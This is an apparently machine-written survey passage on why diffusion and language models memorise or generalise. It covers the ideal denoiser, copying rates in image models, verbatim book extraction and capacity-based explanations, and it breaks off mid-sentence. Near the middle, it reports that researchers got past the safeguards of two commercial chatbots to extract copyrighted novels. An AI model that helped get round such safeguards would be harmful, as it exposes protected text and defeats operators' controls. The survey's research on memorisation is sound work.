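# Why deep generative models memorise and generalise, and what memorisation implies for interpretability

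## How generative models are trained, and why a perfect fit would copy the training data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or pages of text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Deep generative models are neural networks, and two families are especially common. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image, a sound or a protein structure is left. Autoregressive language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another.

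Generative models learn from a finite training set. Occasionally a model stores particular training examples so closely that it can reproduce one almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Usually it generalises, meaning that it produces material that fits the training data without copying any of it. No accepted theory explains why copying is the exception. The question also matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, because an output the network has stored whole needs a different explanation from one it has produced from general patterns.

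### The two training objectives

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights. Training means running the network on examples, computing a number that measures how wrong its output was (the loss), and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. No one chooses the final weights by hand or can simply read off from them what the network has learned, which is why interpretability exists as a field.

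*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of training as a model whose distribution approximates the unknown distribution that the data came from. Developers have only a finite sample from that distribution, so every loss they can compute measures fit to the sample.

For a diffusion model the task is denoising. Take a training image $y$, add random Gaussian noise $n$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and have the network $D$ guess $y$ from the sum. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the loss as

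$$\mathcal{L}(D;\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\lVert D(y+n;\sigma)-y\rVert^{2},$$

which is the squared error of the guess, averaged over training images and over draws of noise. One network handles all noise levels and receives $\sigma$ as an extra input.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler draws pure noise, asks the network for its guess at the clean image, moves the noisy image a short way towards that guess so that the noise level drops a little, and repeats until no noise remains. The direction of each move comes from the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points to where noisy data are more common. Karras and colleagues show that an ideal denoiser supplies it directly:

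$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)=\frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^{2}}.$$

Some systems predict the added noise instead of the clean image, and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, predicts a velocity. In their conference tutorial *Diffusion and Flow Matching*, Bertrand and Massias (2026) treat these approaches as equivalent in theory, so the argument below covers them too.

An autoregressive language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "The food was", to take the example in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), a good model would put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". With $N$ training texts $w$, each a sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the loss has the form given in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024):

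$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\sum_{t}\log\frac{1}{p(w_t\mid w_{<t})}.$$

The loss on each token is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so lowering this loss is the same as raising the probability of the training data, as a lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states. To generate text, the model draws a token from its predictions, appends it and predicts again.

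### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Suppose a diffusion model's network could represent any function, and training found the exact minimum of the loss. Karras and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting function in a few steps.

Let the training images be $y_1,\ldots,y_N$. Fix a noise level and consider a single noisy input $x$. Any of the training images could have produced $x$, given the right noise, but nearby ones are likelier to have done so: the density for $y_i$ is a Gaussian bell curve $\mathcal{N}(x;y_i,\sigma^2 I)$ that falls off with the distance between $x$ and $y_i$. The part of the loss that concerns $x$ is therefore proportional to

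$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;y_i,\sigma^{2}I)\,\lVert D(x;\sigma)-y_i\rVert^{2}.$$

Because $D$ may be any function, its value at $x$ places no restriction on its value elsewhere, and each $x$ poses its own small minimisation problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x;\sigma)$ to zero gives

$$D^{*}(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^{2}/2\sigma^{2}\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^{2}/2\sigma^{2}\right)}.$$

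The best denoiser, $D^{*}$, is a weighted average of the training images, where the weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ was $y_i$ before noise was added. (These weights are unrelated to a network's weights.) Putting $D^{*}$ into the formula for the score gives the empirical score, which depends on the training set alone. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, the sampler computes at every step how likely each training image is to be the source of the current noisy image, and moves towards each one in proportion to that probability.

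The formula does not use a network, and a computer can evaluate it directly for a small dataset. Karras and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The formula can also be fully inspected, because the $w_i$ give the exact share of each training image in each output, and a trained network does not provide these shares.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, uses the smallest possible case, where an "image" is one number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. A noisy input of 0.2 has a squared distance of 0.64 from +1 and 1.44 from −1. At noise variance 4, the formula divides these by 8, and the two exponentials are 0.923 and 0.835. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.525 and 0.475, so the denoiser returns 0.525 − 0.475, or about 0.05. With this much noise, the input gives almost no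 information about which training point it came from, so the best guess is close to the average of the training set. At variance 0.01, the same input gives odds of $e^{40}$ to 1 (more than $10^{17}$ to 1) in favour of +1, and the denoiser returns that training point.

| Noise variance | Weight on +1 | Weight on −1 | Denoiser output | Score at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
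| 1 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.20 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.96 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 (to 17 decimal places) | about $e^{-40}$ | 1 | 80 |

During generation, the input moves from 0.2 according to the score. The denoiser's output always has the same sign as its input, and the score is zero when the input is exactly zero, so a path that starts positive can never cross zero. Positive starting noise therefore always ends at +1, and negative starting noise at −1. A model that had learned this score perfectly would produce only its two training points, each half the time.

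Kamb and Ganguli trace the general case to a feedback loop. As a sample moves closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and pulls the sample harder towards it. A small early lead grows until one image has all the weight. The process amounts to a nearest-neighbour lookup in the training set, which is how *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) includes samples from such a denoiser, and they match training images almost pixel for pixel.

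For real images, the lookup takes over while there is still a lot of noise. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and calculated, for 20 of them, the noise level up to which an image's own averaging weight is guaranteed (with 95% probability) to exceed 0.95. The average was $\sigma = 2.25$. In the usual scaling, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the formula can still pick out the original image when the noise is more than four times as strong as the picture. This is possible because each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the faint evidence from each number adds up. According to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, the exact empirical score leads to copying unless the size of the training set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a grey 32-by-32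 image has 1,024 dimensions, so no real dataset comes close to the required size.

A matching result holds for language models. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) splits the loss into a fixed part, the entropy of the training set's next-token frequencies, and a part that measures how far the model's predictions are from those frequencies. The second part is zero when the predictions match the frequencies, so the best prediction in any context is the frequency with which each token followed that context in training. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this as a lemma. If "The food was" opens ten training texts and "delicious" comes next in six of them, the optimal probability of "delicious" is 0.6. A long context often occurs only once, and then the optimal probability of the token that followed it is 1. Without a prompt, a model at this optimum would sample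 an opening from the training set, soon reach a passage that occurs in only one training text, and copy the rest of that text.

The parallel is incomplete. Adding Gaussian noise to a training image can produce any input, so the diffusion loss determines the best output for every possible input. The next-token loss determines the best predictions only for contexts that occur in the training set. If no training text begins with a given prompt, the model's predictions for that prompt don't affect the loss, and what it writes depends entirely on how it extends what it has learned.

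### Why an exact fit is harmless in classification

For most of its history, machine learning research studied supervised problems, in which a model learns to label inputs correctly. According to classical theory, a model flexible enough to fit any labels risked predicting badly on new inputs, like a wiggly polynomial that passes through every data point but predicts badly between them. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how they trained successful image classifiers on random labels, which the networks learned perfectly. The same kind of network predicted well on new images when trained with the true labels, so the capacity to memorise everything did not prevent generalisation. Later work on "benign overfitting" showed how a model can fit even noisy labels exactly and still predict well. It learns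 the common structure and adds a narrow correction around each odd example, which barely changes predictions elsewhere.

That account depends on the gaps between training points. A classifier's loss measures only its outputs at the training inputs, so a classifier can reach zero loss and still be a simple function everywhere else. Diffusion training fills the gaps by adding noise to the training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that the loss cannot reach zero, because different training images can lead to the same noisy input. In the example above, an input of 0.2 at variance 4 could have come from either +1 or −1, and the best guess, 0.05, matches neither. Only one function attains the lowest possible loss, and it copies the training data. So although a classifier can fit its data perfectly and still generalise,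 a diffusion model that reaches its lowest possible loss fails at its purpose of generating new images.

Bertrand and Massias extend the criticism to all generative models without regularisation, meaning anything that prevents an exact fit to the training data. Since real models do produce new images, something must be preventing that fit. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model must come from its failure to learn the ideal score. This is correct but incomplete, because most ways of missing the ideal score would produce noise or blur. We also need to explain why the errors made in training lead to plausible new faces and landscapes. Marion and Wu sort the existing proposals by what prevents the exact fit: a network too small for its dataset, an optimisation process that stops or settles before it reaches the minimum, or an architecture that cannot easily express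 the empirical score.

### Novelty, fidelity and the measures of memorisation

Marion and Wu divide "generalisation" into novelty and fidelity, and a model can have one without the other. Novelty means that a model's samples are not copies of training examples. Fidelity means that the samples match the true data distribution in quality and variety. Pure static is perfectly novel but has no fidelity. A model that replays its training set has no novelty, and Marion and Wu credit it with high fidelity, though this depends on how fidelity is measured. Chen notes that the output of the exact empirical score, a set of isolated points, has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions) from any smooth density. The usual measure for images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), is more lenient. It compares summary statistics of generated and real images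 as an image-recognition network represents them, and a model can score well on it by copying, so novelty has to be tested separately.

The most common test for images divides the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by the distance to its second nearest. Bonnaire and colleagues and Dodson and colleagues count the image as memorised if this ratio is below 1/3, because a new image should be roughly as far from one of its nearest training images as from the other, while a copy is much closer to one. Bertrand and Massias note that both the distance measure and the factor of 1/3 can vary. The cut-off is fairly coarse when data are sparse. In the two-point example, any output between 0.5 and 2 would count as a copy of +1. Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the training set contains two near-identical versions of a photograph, a generated copy is close to both, so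 the ratio is near 1 and the copy isn't counted.

Pixel distances also miss a copy that the model has shifted or recoloured. Many researchers therefore compare images by their features, the numbers that a separate network computes to summarise each image. Marion and Wu use features from SSCD, a network built for detecting copied images, and count a sample as memorised when its cosine similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 (the maximum is 1). *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compares texts by such features and reports far higher rates of memorisation than one would expect from earlier work that matched strings. Part of that gap may be real copying that string matching overlooks. But two solutions to the same exercise will resemble each other whether or not the model stored one of them, so a high similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long run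 of identical words.

The strictest test for language models checks whether they reproduce training text word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025), for instance, cuts a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the exact suffix. The simplest version always takes the model's most probable next token, which gives a yes or no for each text. A probabilistic version measures how likely the suffix is when the model samples its tokens at random, as deployed systems usually do. This can matter a good deal, because a suffix with a 1% chance of appearing in one attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred.

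*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a further relaxation that adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small distance of the true suffix, so that a copy with a changed comma is also included. It also describes a safeguard for text that a model can predict without having stored any particular document, such as a list of the months. Researchers compute the same probability for texts outside the training set, and count a training text as memorised only if its probability reaches a threshold set using those outside texts.

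Counterfactual memorisation builds that comparison into the definition. Let $A(S)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a subset $S$ of the data, and let $M$ measure its performance on an example $x$. Following the definition in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the memorisation of $x$ is the average performance of models that had $x$ in their training data minus the average for models that did not:

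$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\,M(A(S),x)-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\,M(A(S'),x).$$

The list of months scores near zero, because a model trained without that one document does just as well, while a stranger's telephone number scores high. This is arguably the cleanest of the measures, but it also takes the most compute, because a direct estimate requires many training runs, which is infeasible for the largest models. It can also give a higher or lower result than the continuation test. A model may recite a famous speech even though removing any one document would change nothing, because hundreds of others quote it. It may also predict an obscure paragraph noticeably better for having trained on it, yet be unable to recite a line of it.

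## Evidence that models copy training data, and that models trained on different data agree

A model that reached the exact minimum of its loss would always copy its training data. Researchers have found copies in the outputs of real models, but they are rare and concentrated in material that the training set repeats. With enough data, two diffusion models that share no training images can also turn the same starting noise into nearly the same new image, which they could not do if each fit its training data exactly.

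### Copying in image models

Two studies from the winter of 2022–23 showed that large diffusion models copy training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained one model on 300 faces and another on 3,000, and both produced outright copies. A model trained on the whole face dataset produced faces that closely resembled training images without matching them. The team detected no copying in a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. They did find copying in Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model with a far larger training set, so a large training set does not by itself prevent copying. They probably undercounted Stable Diffusion's copies, because they searched only 12 million of its roughly two billion training images.

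Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter standard, counting only near-identical reproductions of a whole training image. A recognisable but new portrait of Barack Obama did not qualify. They searched for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered 94, or 109 including near-copies they identified by eye. The 94 are roughly one in 3,700 of the images most likely to be copied. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, which is to be expected because the search started from duplicated images.

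Duplication raises the risk of copying, but Nasr and colleagues' tests on unusual images show that a model can also store an image that occurs only once in its training data. Imagen, a Google model, reproduced 3 of the 500 training images that least resembled the others, and each of the three occurred only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. The researchers suggest that Imagen copies more because it is larger (2 billion parameters against 890 million), was trained for longer and had a smaller dataset. Their comparison can't separate these causes, because the two models differ in all three.

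Small models allow cleaner experiments. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained the same 3.9-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, drew 500 samples from each model and counted how many were very close to a training image.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
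| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying drops from nearly universal to nearly absent within a tenfold increase in data. The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Majhi and Bagchi compared those samples with only 2,000 of the training images, and with 500 samples they could easily miss rare copying. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from 16 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset, and found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

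Majhi and Bagchi also show that tests for copying can easily raise false alarms. If a model generates only very typical images, they will be closer to the training set, on average, than real unseen images are, even if the model has copied nothing. An older statistical test for data copying flagged 10 of 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. Their procedure compares each suspect image with control images that the model has not memorised. On a benchmark of 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 supposedly memorised, it confirmed 36 at an expected false-discovery rate of 5%. A variant that is more sensitive to occasional copying confirmed 46.

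### Copying without matching pixels

Somepalli and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced an object or a layout from a training image while changing its details, which they called reconstructive memory. Newer models still do this. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) traced an image template from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 3.5. Version 3.5 no longer reproduced the whole template, but its output kept recognisable parts, such as a person in a particular pose.

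A model can also treat its training images differently without reproducing any part of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They add the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen images, have the model denoise both, and compute how much larger the error on unseen images is, relative to the error on training images:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{E_{\text{unseen}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}-1.$$

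Here $E_{\text{unseen}}$ and $E_{\text{train}}$ are the average squared errors on unseen images and training images at noise level $\sigma$. A value of 0.2 would mean that the model's error is 20% larger on unseen images. The gap was substantial in every model tested. It grew with training time and model size, and it was larger for smaller datasets. After long enough training, the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling, which is ordinary overfitting.

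The gap peaks at intermediate noise levels, and Kaiser and Kollmann explain why with points on a circle. They alternate training points with unseen ones and use the ideal denoiser $D^{*}$ from the previous section, but blur every training point by an amount $\delta$ to imitate the errors of a real network. The result is

$$D_\delta(x;\sigma)=\frac{\delta^{2}x+\sigma^{2}D^{*}(x;\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^{2}},\qquad \tilde\sigma^{2}=\sigma^{2}+\delta^{2}.$$

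This denoiser computes the ideal denoiser's output for a higher noise level and mixes it with the unchanged input. When the noise is strong, it returns something close to the average of all training points, so its error is equally high on training and unseen points. When the noise is much weaker than $\delta$, it barely changes its input, so its error is again similar on both. It pulls towards individual training points only at intermediate noise levels, which reduces the error if the correct output is one of them. This gap between training and unseen points shrinks when $\delta$ is larger or the training points are more densely packed. The toy model reproduces the shape of the measured curves, but this doesn't establish that real networks err in the same way.

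Models show a related bias when they generate images. With longer training and larger models, the model's guesses at the clean image partway through generation become more similar to training images relative to unseen ones. Their similarity to unseen images does not fall, so the model gets better at producing realistic images in general while also becoming more biased towards its training data. Nasr and colleagues found something similar in 2023. As their CIFAR-10 models improved during training, the share of training images the researchers could identify as such rose from 7% to nearly 100%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

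### Copying in language models

Nicholas Carlini, Katherine Lee and other researchers developed the standard tests for extracting training text between 2021 and 2023. By late 2022, Somepalli and colleagues had summarised the main pattern. Language models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text is repeated in the training set and when the prompt includes more of it. Models that show no overfitting by the usual measures also reproduce training text.

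These early studies mostly reported averages over random passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead measured extraction from individual books, testing 200 of them on 14 models with public weights. They ran the probabilistic continuation test throughout each book, with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, and counted a passage as extracted if the exact continuation had a probability of at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

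Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Yet it memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given just the opening words of the *Harry Potter* book, it produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. For each of two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies within passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

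| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

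All three models had both books in their training data. Like *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, most of the 200 books are not heavily memorised, and those that are heavily memorised are often very popular. Popular books are quoted all over the internet, so their text is effectively repeated in the training data. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines with many copies online.

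Larger models usually store more, as do newer generations of Llama, but models of similar size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a slightly larger model from Alibaba, memorised 5.8%. Prompt length affects how much of the stored text can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same, so any single extraction rate is a lower bound on what a model has stored.

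Cooper and colleagues used a novel published after Llama's training data ended to check whether the models could simply be guessing well. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, no passage reached a probability of even $10^{-13}$%, far below the threshold, so ordinary skill at predicting English doesn't produce 50 exact tokens of an unseen novel.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book they could recover in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the same *Harry Potter* book, the best results were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, while the other two complied only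 after the researchers got around their safeguards. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them by memorisation. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its result doesn't show how much of the book its weights contain.

### Overfitting or a faithful copy of the data

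Repeated text and images make memorisation harder to define. If a famous picture makes up a noticeable share of the data, a perfect model of that data should sometimes produce it. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) separates this case from overfitting by counting degrees of freedom.

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy a much smaller region of the space of all combinations. Mathematicians model this region as a manifold, a surface that can be curved and has fewer dimensions than the space around it. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the number of independent directions in which one can change it slightly and stay on the surface. An image with $d$ pixel values and $\ell$ independent constraints has $\mathrm{LID}=d-\ell$. If the constraints permit no change,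 the LID is zero and the surface is a single point.

Ross and colleagues compare two such dimensions at a training image $x$: $\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$ for the true data distribution and $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)$ for the distribution the model has learned. Their manifold memorisation hypothesis holds that a model memorises $x$ where its own dimension is too small:

- In overfitting-driven memorisation, $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)<\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$. The model permits less variation than the data do.
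- In data-driven memorisation, the two are about equal and both are small. The model is right about the data, and the data leave little room for variation.

The dimension need not be zero, since a model that fixes a training image's layout but varies its colours has lost only some of its degrees of freedom. The framework therefore covers reconstructive memory. *Losing dimensions* (2024) reports experiments in which the estimated dimension of what a diffusion model had learned fell smoothly as its training set shrank, which is evidence that the loss is gradual.

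A small experiment by Ross and colleagues shows both kinds of memorisation in a single model. They drew 100 training points from a distribution that puts some of its probability on a circle and the rest on the circle's exact centre. By chance, one training point sat alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The diffusion model overfitted to that point, producing near-copies of it although the true distribution continues on either side. It also reproduced the centre, as the true distribution requires. On CIFAR-10, they found that exact copies mostly corresponded to training images with a low $\mathrm{LID}_*$, which suggests that the data caused the copying, while partial copies had a normal $\mathrm{LID}_*$ and a reduced $\mathrm{LID}_\theta$, which suggests overfitting. The estimates overlap, however, because a plain object on a plain background has a low dimension whether or not the model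 has memorised it.

More data or a better architecture can reduce overfitting, but only changing the data, for example by removing duplicates, will stop a model from reproducing what the data really contain. Detailed prompts make both kinds of memorisation more likely because a caption adds constraints. The dimension given a caption can therefore never exceed the dimension without it, and images that match the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" can vary very little.

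Researchers disagree about whether the copying of duplicates is data-driven. Ross and colleagues prove that if independent draws from a distribution can repeat exactly, the distribution must put positive probability on single points, where the dimension is zero. They therefore class the copying of duplicates as data-driven. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) rejects this classification and treats duplication as a bias in sampling, not a property of the data. Which classification is right depends on what counts as the true distribution. If it is whatever a web crawler collects, then a logo's thousand repetitions are part of it. If it is the range of pictures that people might make, the repetitions are an accident of collection, and a model that reproduces the logo has learned the wrong distribution. The proof cannot settle which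 definition to use, because it assumes that the training images are independent draws from the true distribution.

Researchers have not yet used the framework to classify the copies that started the debate. For Stable Diffusion, Ross and colleagues found lower model dimensions at 86 memorised images than at non-memorised images, but no method can estimate $\mathrm{LID}_*$ for images of that size. The framework also does not apply directly to text, because token sequences are discrete.

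### Two models with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, tested directly for generalisation. They took CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced the images to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They then formed pairs of subsets with no image in common, with 1 to 100,000 images in each subset. They trained one denoiser on each subset and generated images with both denoisers in a pair, starting from the same noise.

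When trained on 100 images or fewer, each model reproduced faces from its own subset, so the two models generated different people. With 1,000 images, the outputs resembled training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set. At that size, the models also denoised unseen faces just as accurately as training faces at every noise level. The same convergence occurred with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network architecture.

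An exact fit could not have produced this agreement, because two disjoint training sets have different empirical scores and lead to different copies. The agreement was also surprising given the amount of data. Without strong assumptions, the number of samples needed to estimate a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, and these images have 6,400 pixels. Earlier generative models gave no reason to expect agreement either. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders can rotate their input noise freely without changing the distribution of their output, so each training run pairs noise with images differently. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the score determines the whole path from noise to image, so two models that learn the same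 score will make the same picture from the same noise.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces and two architectures, one convolutional and one a transformer. Images from the same noise were more alike across the two datasets than they were to their nearest training images. Much of the agreement turned out to need no deep network. The best denoiser that can only multiply and add is

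$$D(x;\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^{2}I)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average training image and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixels vary together. Two random sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so this formula turns the same noise into almost the same blurry face for both, and the deep networks' outputs resemble that face. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the averages or variances differed, agreement dropped markedly. But the formula leaves a good deal unexplained. Across individual samples, closeness to its prediction correlated only weakly with agreement between the networks ($r=0.244$), and the sharp detail in their faces must come from elsewhere. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute it to a built-in preference for wave-like patterns that follow an image's contours.

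The agreement also has limits. In one example from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, their two 100,000-image models start from the same noise, diverge about halfway through and produce different faces. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the main result with disjoint sets of 100,000 faces, then started the models from lightly noised photographs instead of pure noise. At the lowest noise level tested, the similarity between the two models' denoising directions was only 0.55, where 1 means identical. The final images still looked alike because the corrections at that noise level are tiny, but the models had not learned the same fine structure. Even perfect agreement would not prove either model right, because two networks with the same bias can make the same mistake.

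None of these experiments explains why copying stops so early. According to the calculation for an exact fit, a model should keep copying until its training set is exponentially large, but Majhi and Bagchi's CIFAR-10 models had almost stopped at 1,000 images. The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained the same network on the same 1,000 images for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000, copies rose from 2 to 24 in 500 samples. It is also unclear why one language model stores half of a novel when another of the same size stores a twentieth of it, or how the same weights can produce both the text of *1984* and passages that no one has written before.

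## The view that models generalise when they lack room to memorise

The simplest explanation for why a model stops copying is that its weights can no longer store the whole training set. When the weights can store every example, doing so gives the lowest loss. When the training set is too large, the network can lower its loss further only by using what the examples have in common, and those shared patterns also let it produce new material. This would explain why Majhi and Bagchi's CIFAR-10 models nearly stopped copying when the training set grew and the network stayed the same size.

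### Dataset size and model size in diffusion

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) put forward this view for diffusion models in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. They describe memorisation and generalisation as mutually exclusive in these models, whereas classifiers can do both at once. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) summarise the hypothesis as the claim that a diffusion model generalises because it fails to memorise, which happens when the dataset is large and the network comparatively narrow.

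*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports the view with two mathematical results. First, for data in well-separated clusters, the empirical score has a lower training loss than the true score, by a margin that stays large for any realistic number of examples, so a good optimiser will push a large enough network towards copying. Second, a network needs more weights to represent the empirical score as the dataset grows, because that score depends on every training example, while a compact network can represent the true score. A network of fixed size therefore eventually becomes too small to copy a growing dataset. The paper also reports that removing weights from diffusion transformers reduced memorisation without harming image quality.

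Gu and colleagues measured how much a diffusion model can memorise. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, and estimated the largest subset at which 90% of generated images were copies of training images.

| Network and images | Largest training set memorised |
|---|---|
| Baseline (32 by 32 pixels) | about 1,000 images |
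| 2.5 times as wide (219 million parameters) | about 5,000 |
| 6 times as many blocks per resolution (138 million parameters) | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Baseline, 16 by 16 pixels | just over 4,000 |
| Baseline, 8 by 8 pixels | about 8,000 |

The network memorised about four times as many images at 16 by 16 pixels as at 32 by 32, where each image contains four times as many numbers. The total was roughly three million pixel values in both cases, as expected if capacity is fixed. At 8 by 8 pixels the total fell to about 1.5 million, so capacity is only roughly constant. Parameter count is also a poor guide to capacity. Adding width increased memorisation far more than adding depth, and beyond six blocks more depth reduced it. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training, cut copying from 92% to 14% at a strong setting (0.05) without removing any parameters.

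Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs with captions that named the subject. When they updated all the weights of its denoising network, 46.9% of the images it generated were copies. When they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, 8.8% were copies with a large adapter and 5.2% with one a quarter of its size.

### The switch to copying in a model with countable slots

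Real networks have no obvious unit of storage, so *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting that has one. The data come from $K$ Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with variance $s^2$, and the model is also a mixture of $M$ clusters, with trainable centres and width. The model can match the true distribution when $M=K$. If it instead has one cluster of zero width on each of the $N$ training points, it becomes the ideal denoiser $D^*$, which only copies training points.

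Buchanan and colleagues suppose that training ends up copying whenever copying gives the lower loss. They compare the true denoiser with one that stores $M$ of the $N$ training points and ignores the rest. Both have a higher training loss than $D^*$, by approximately

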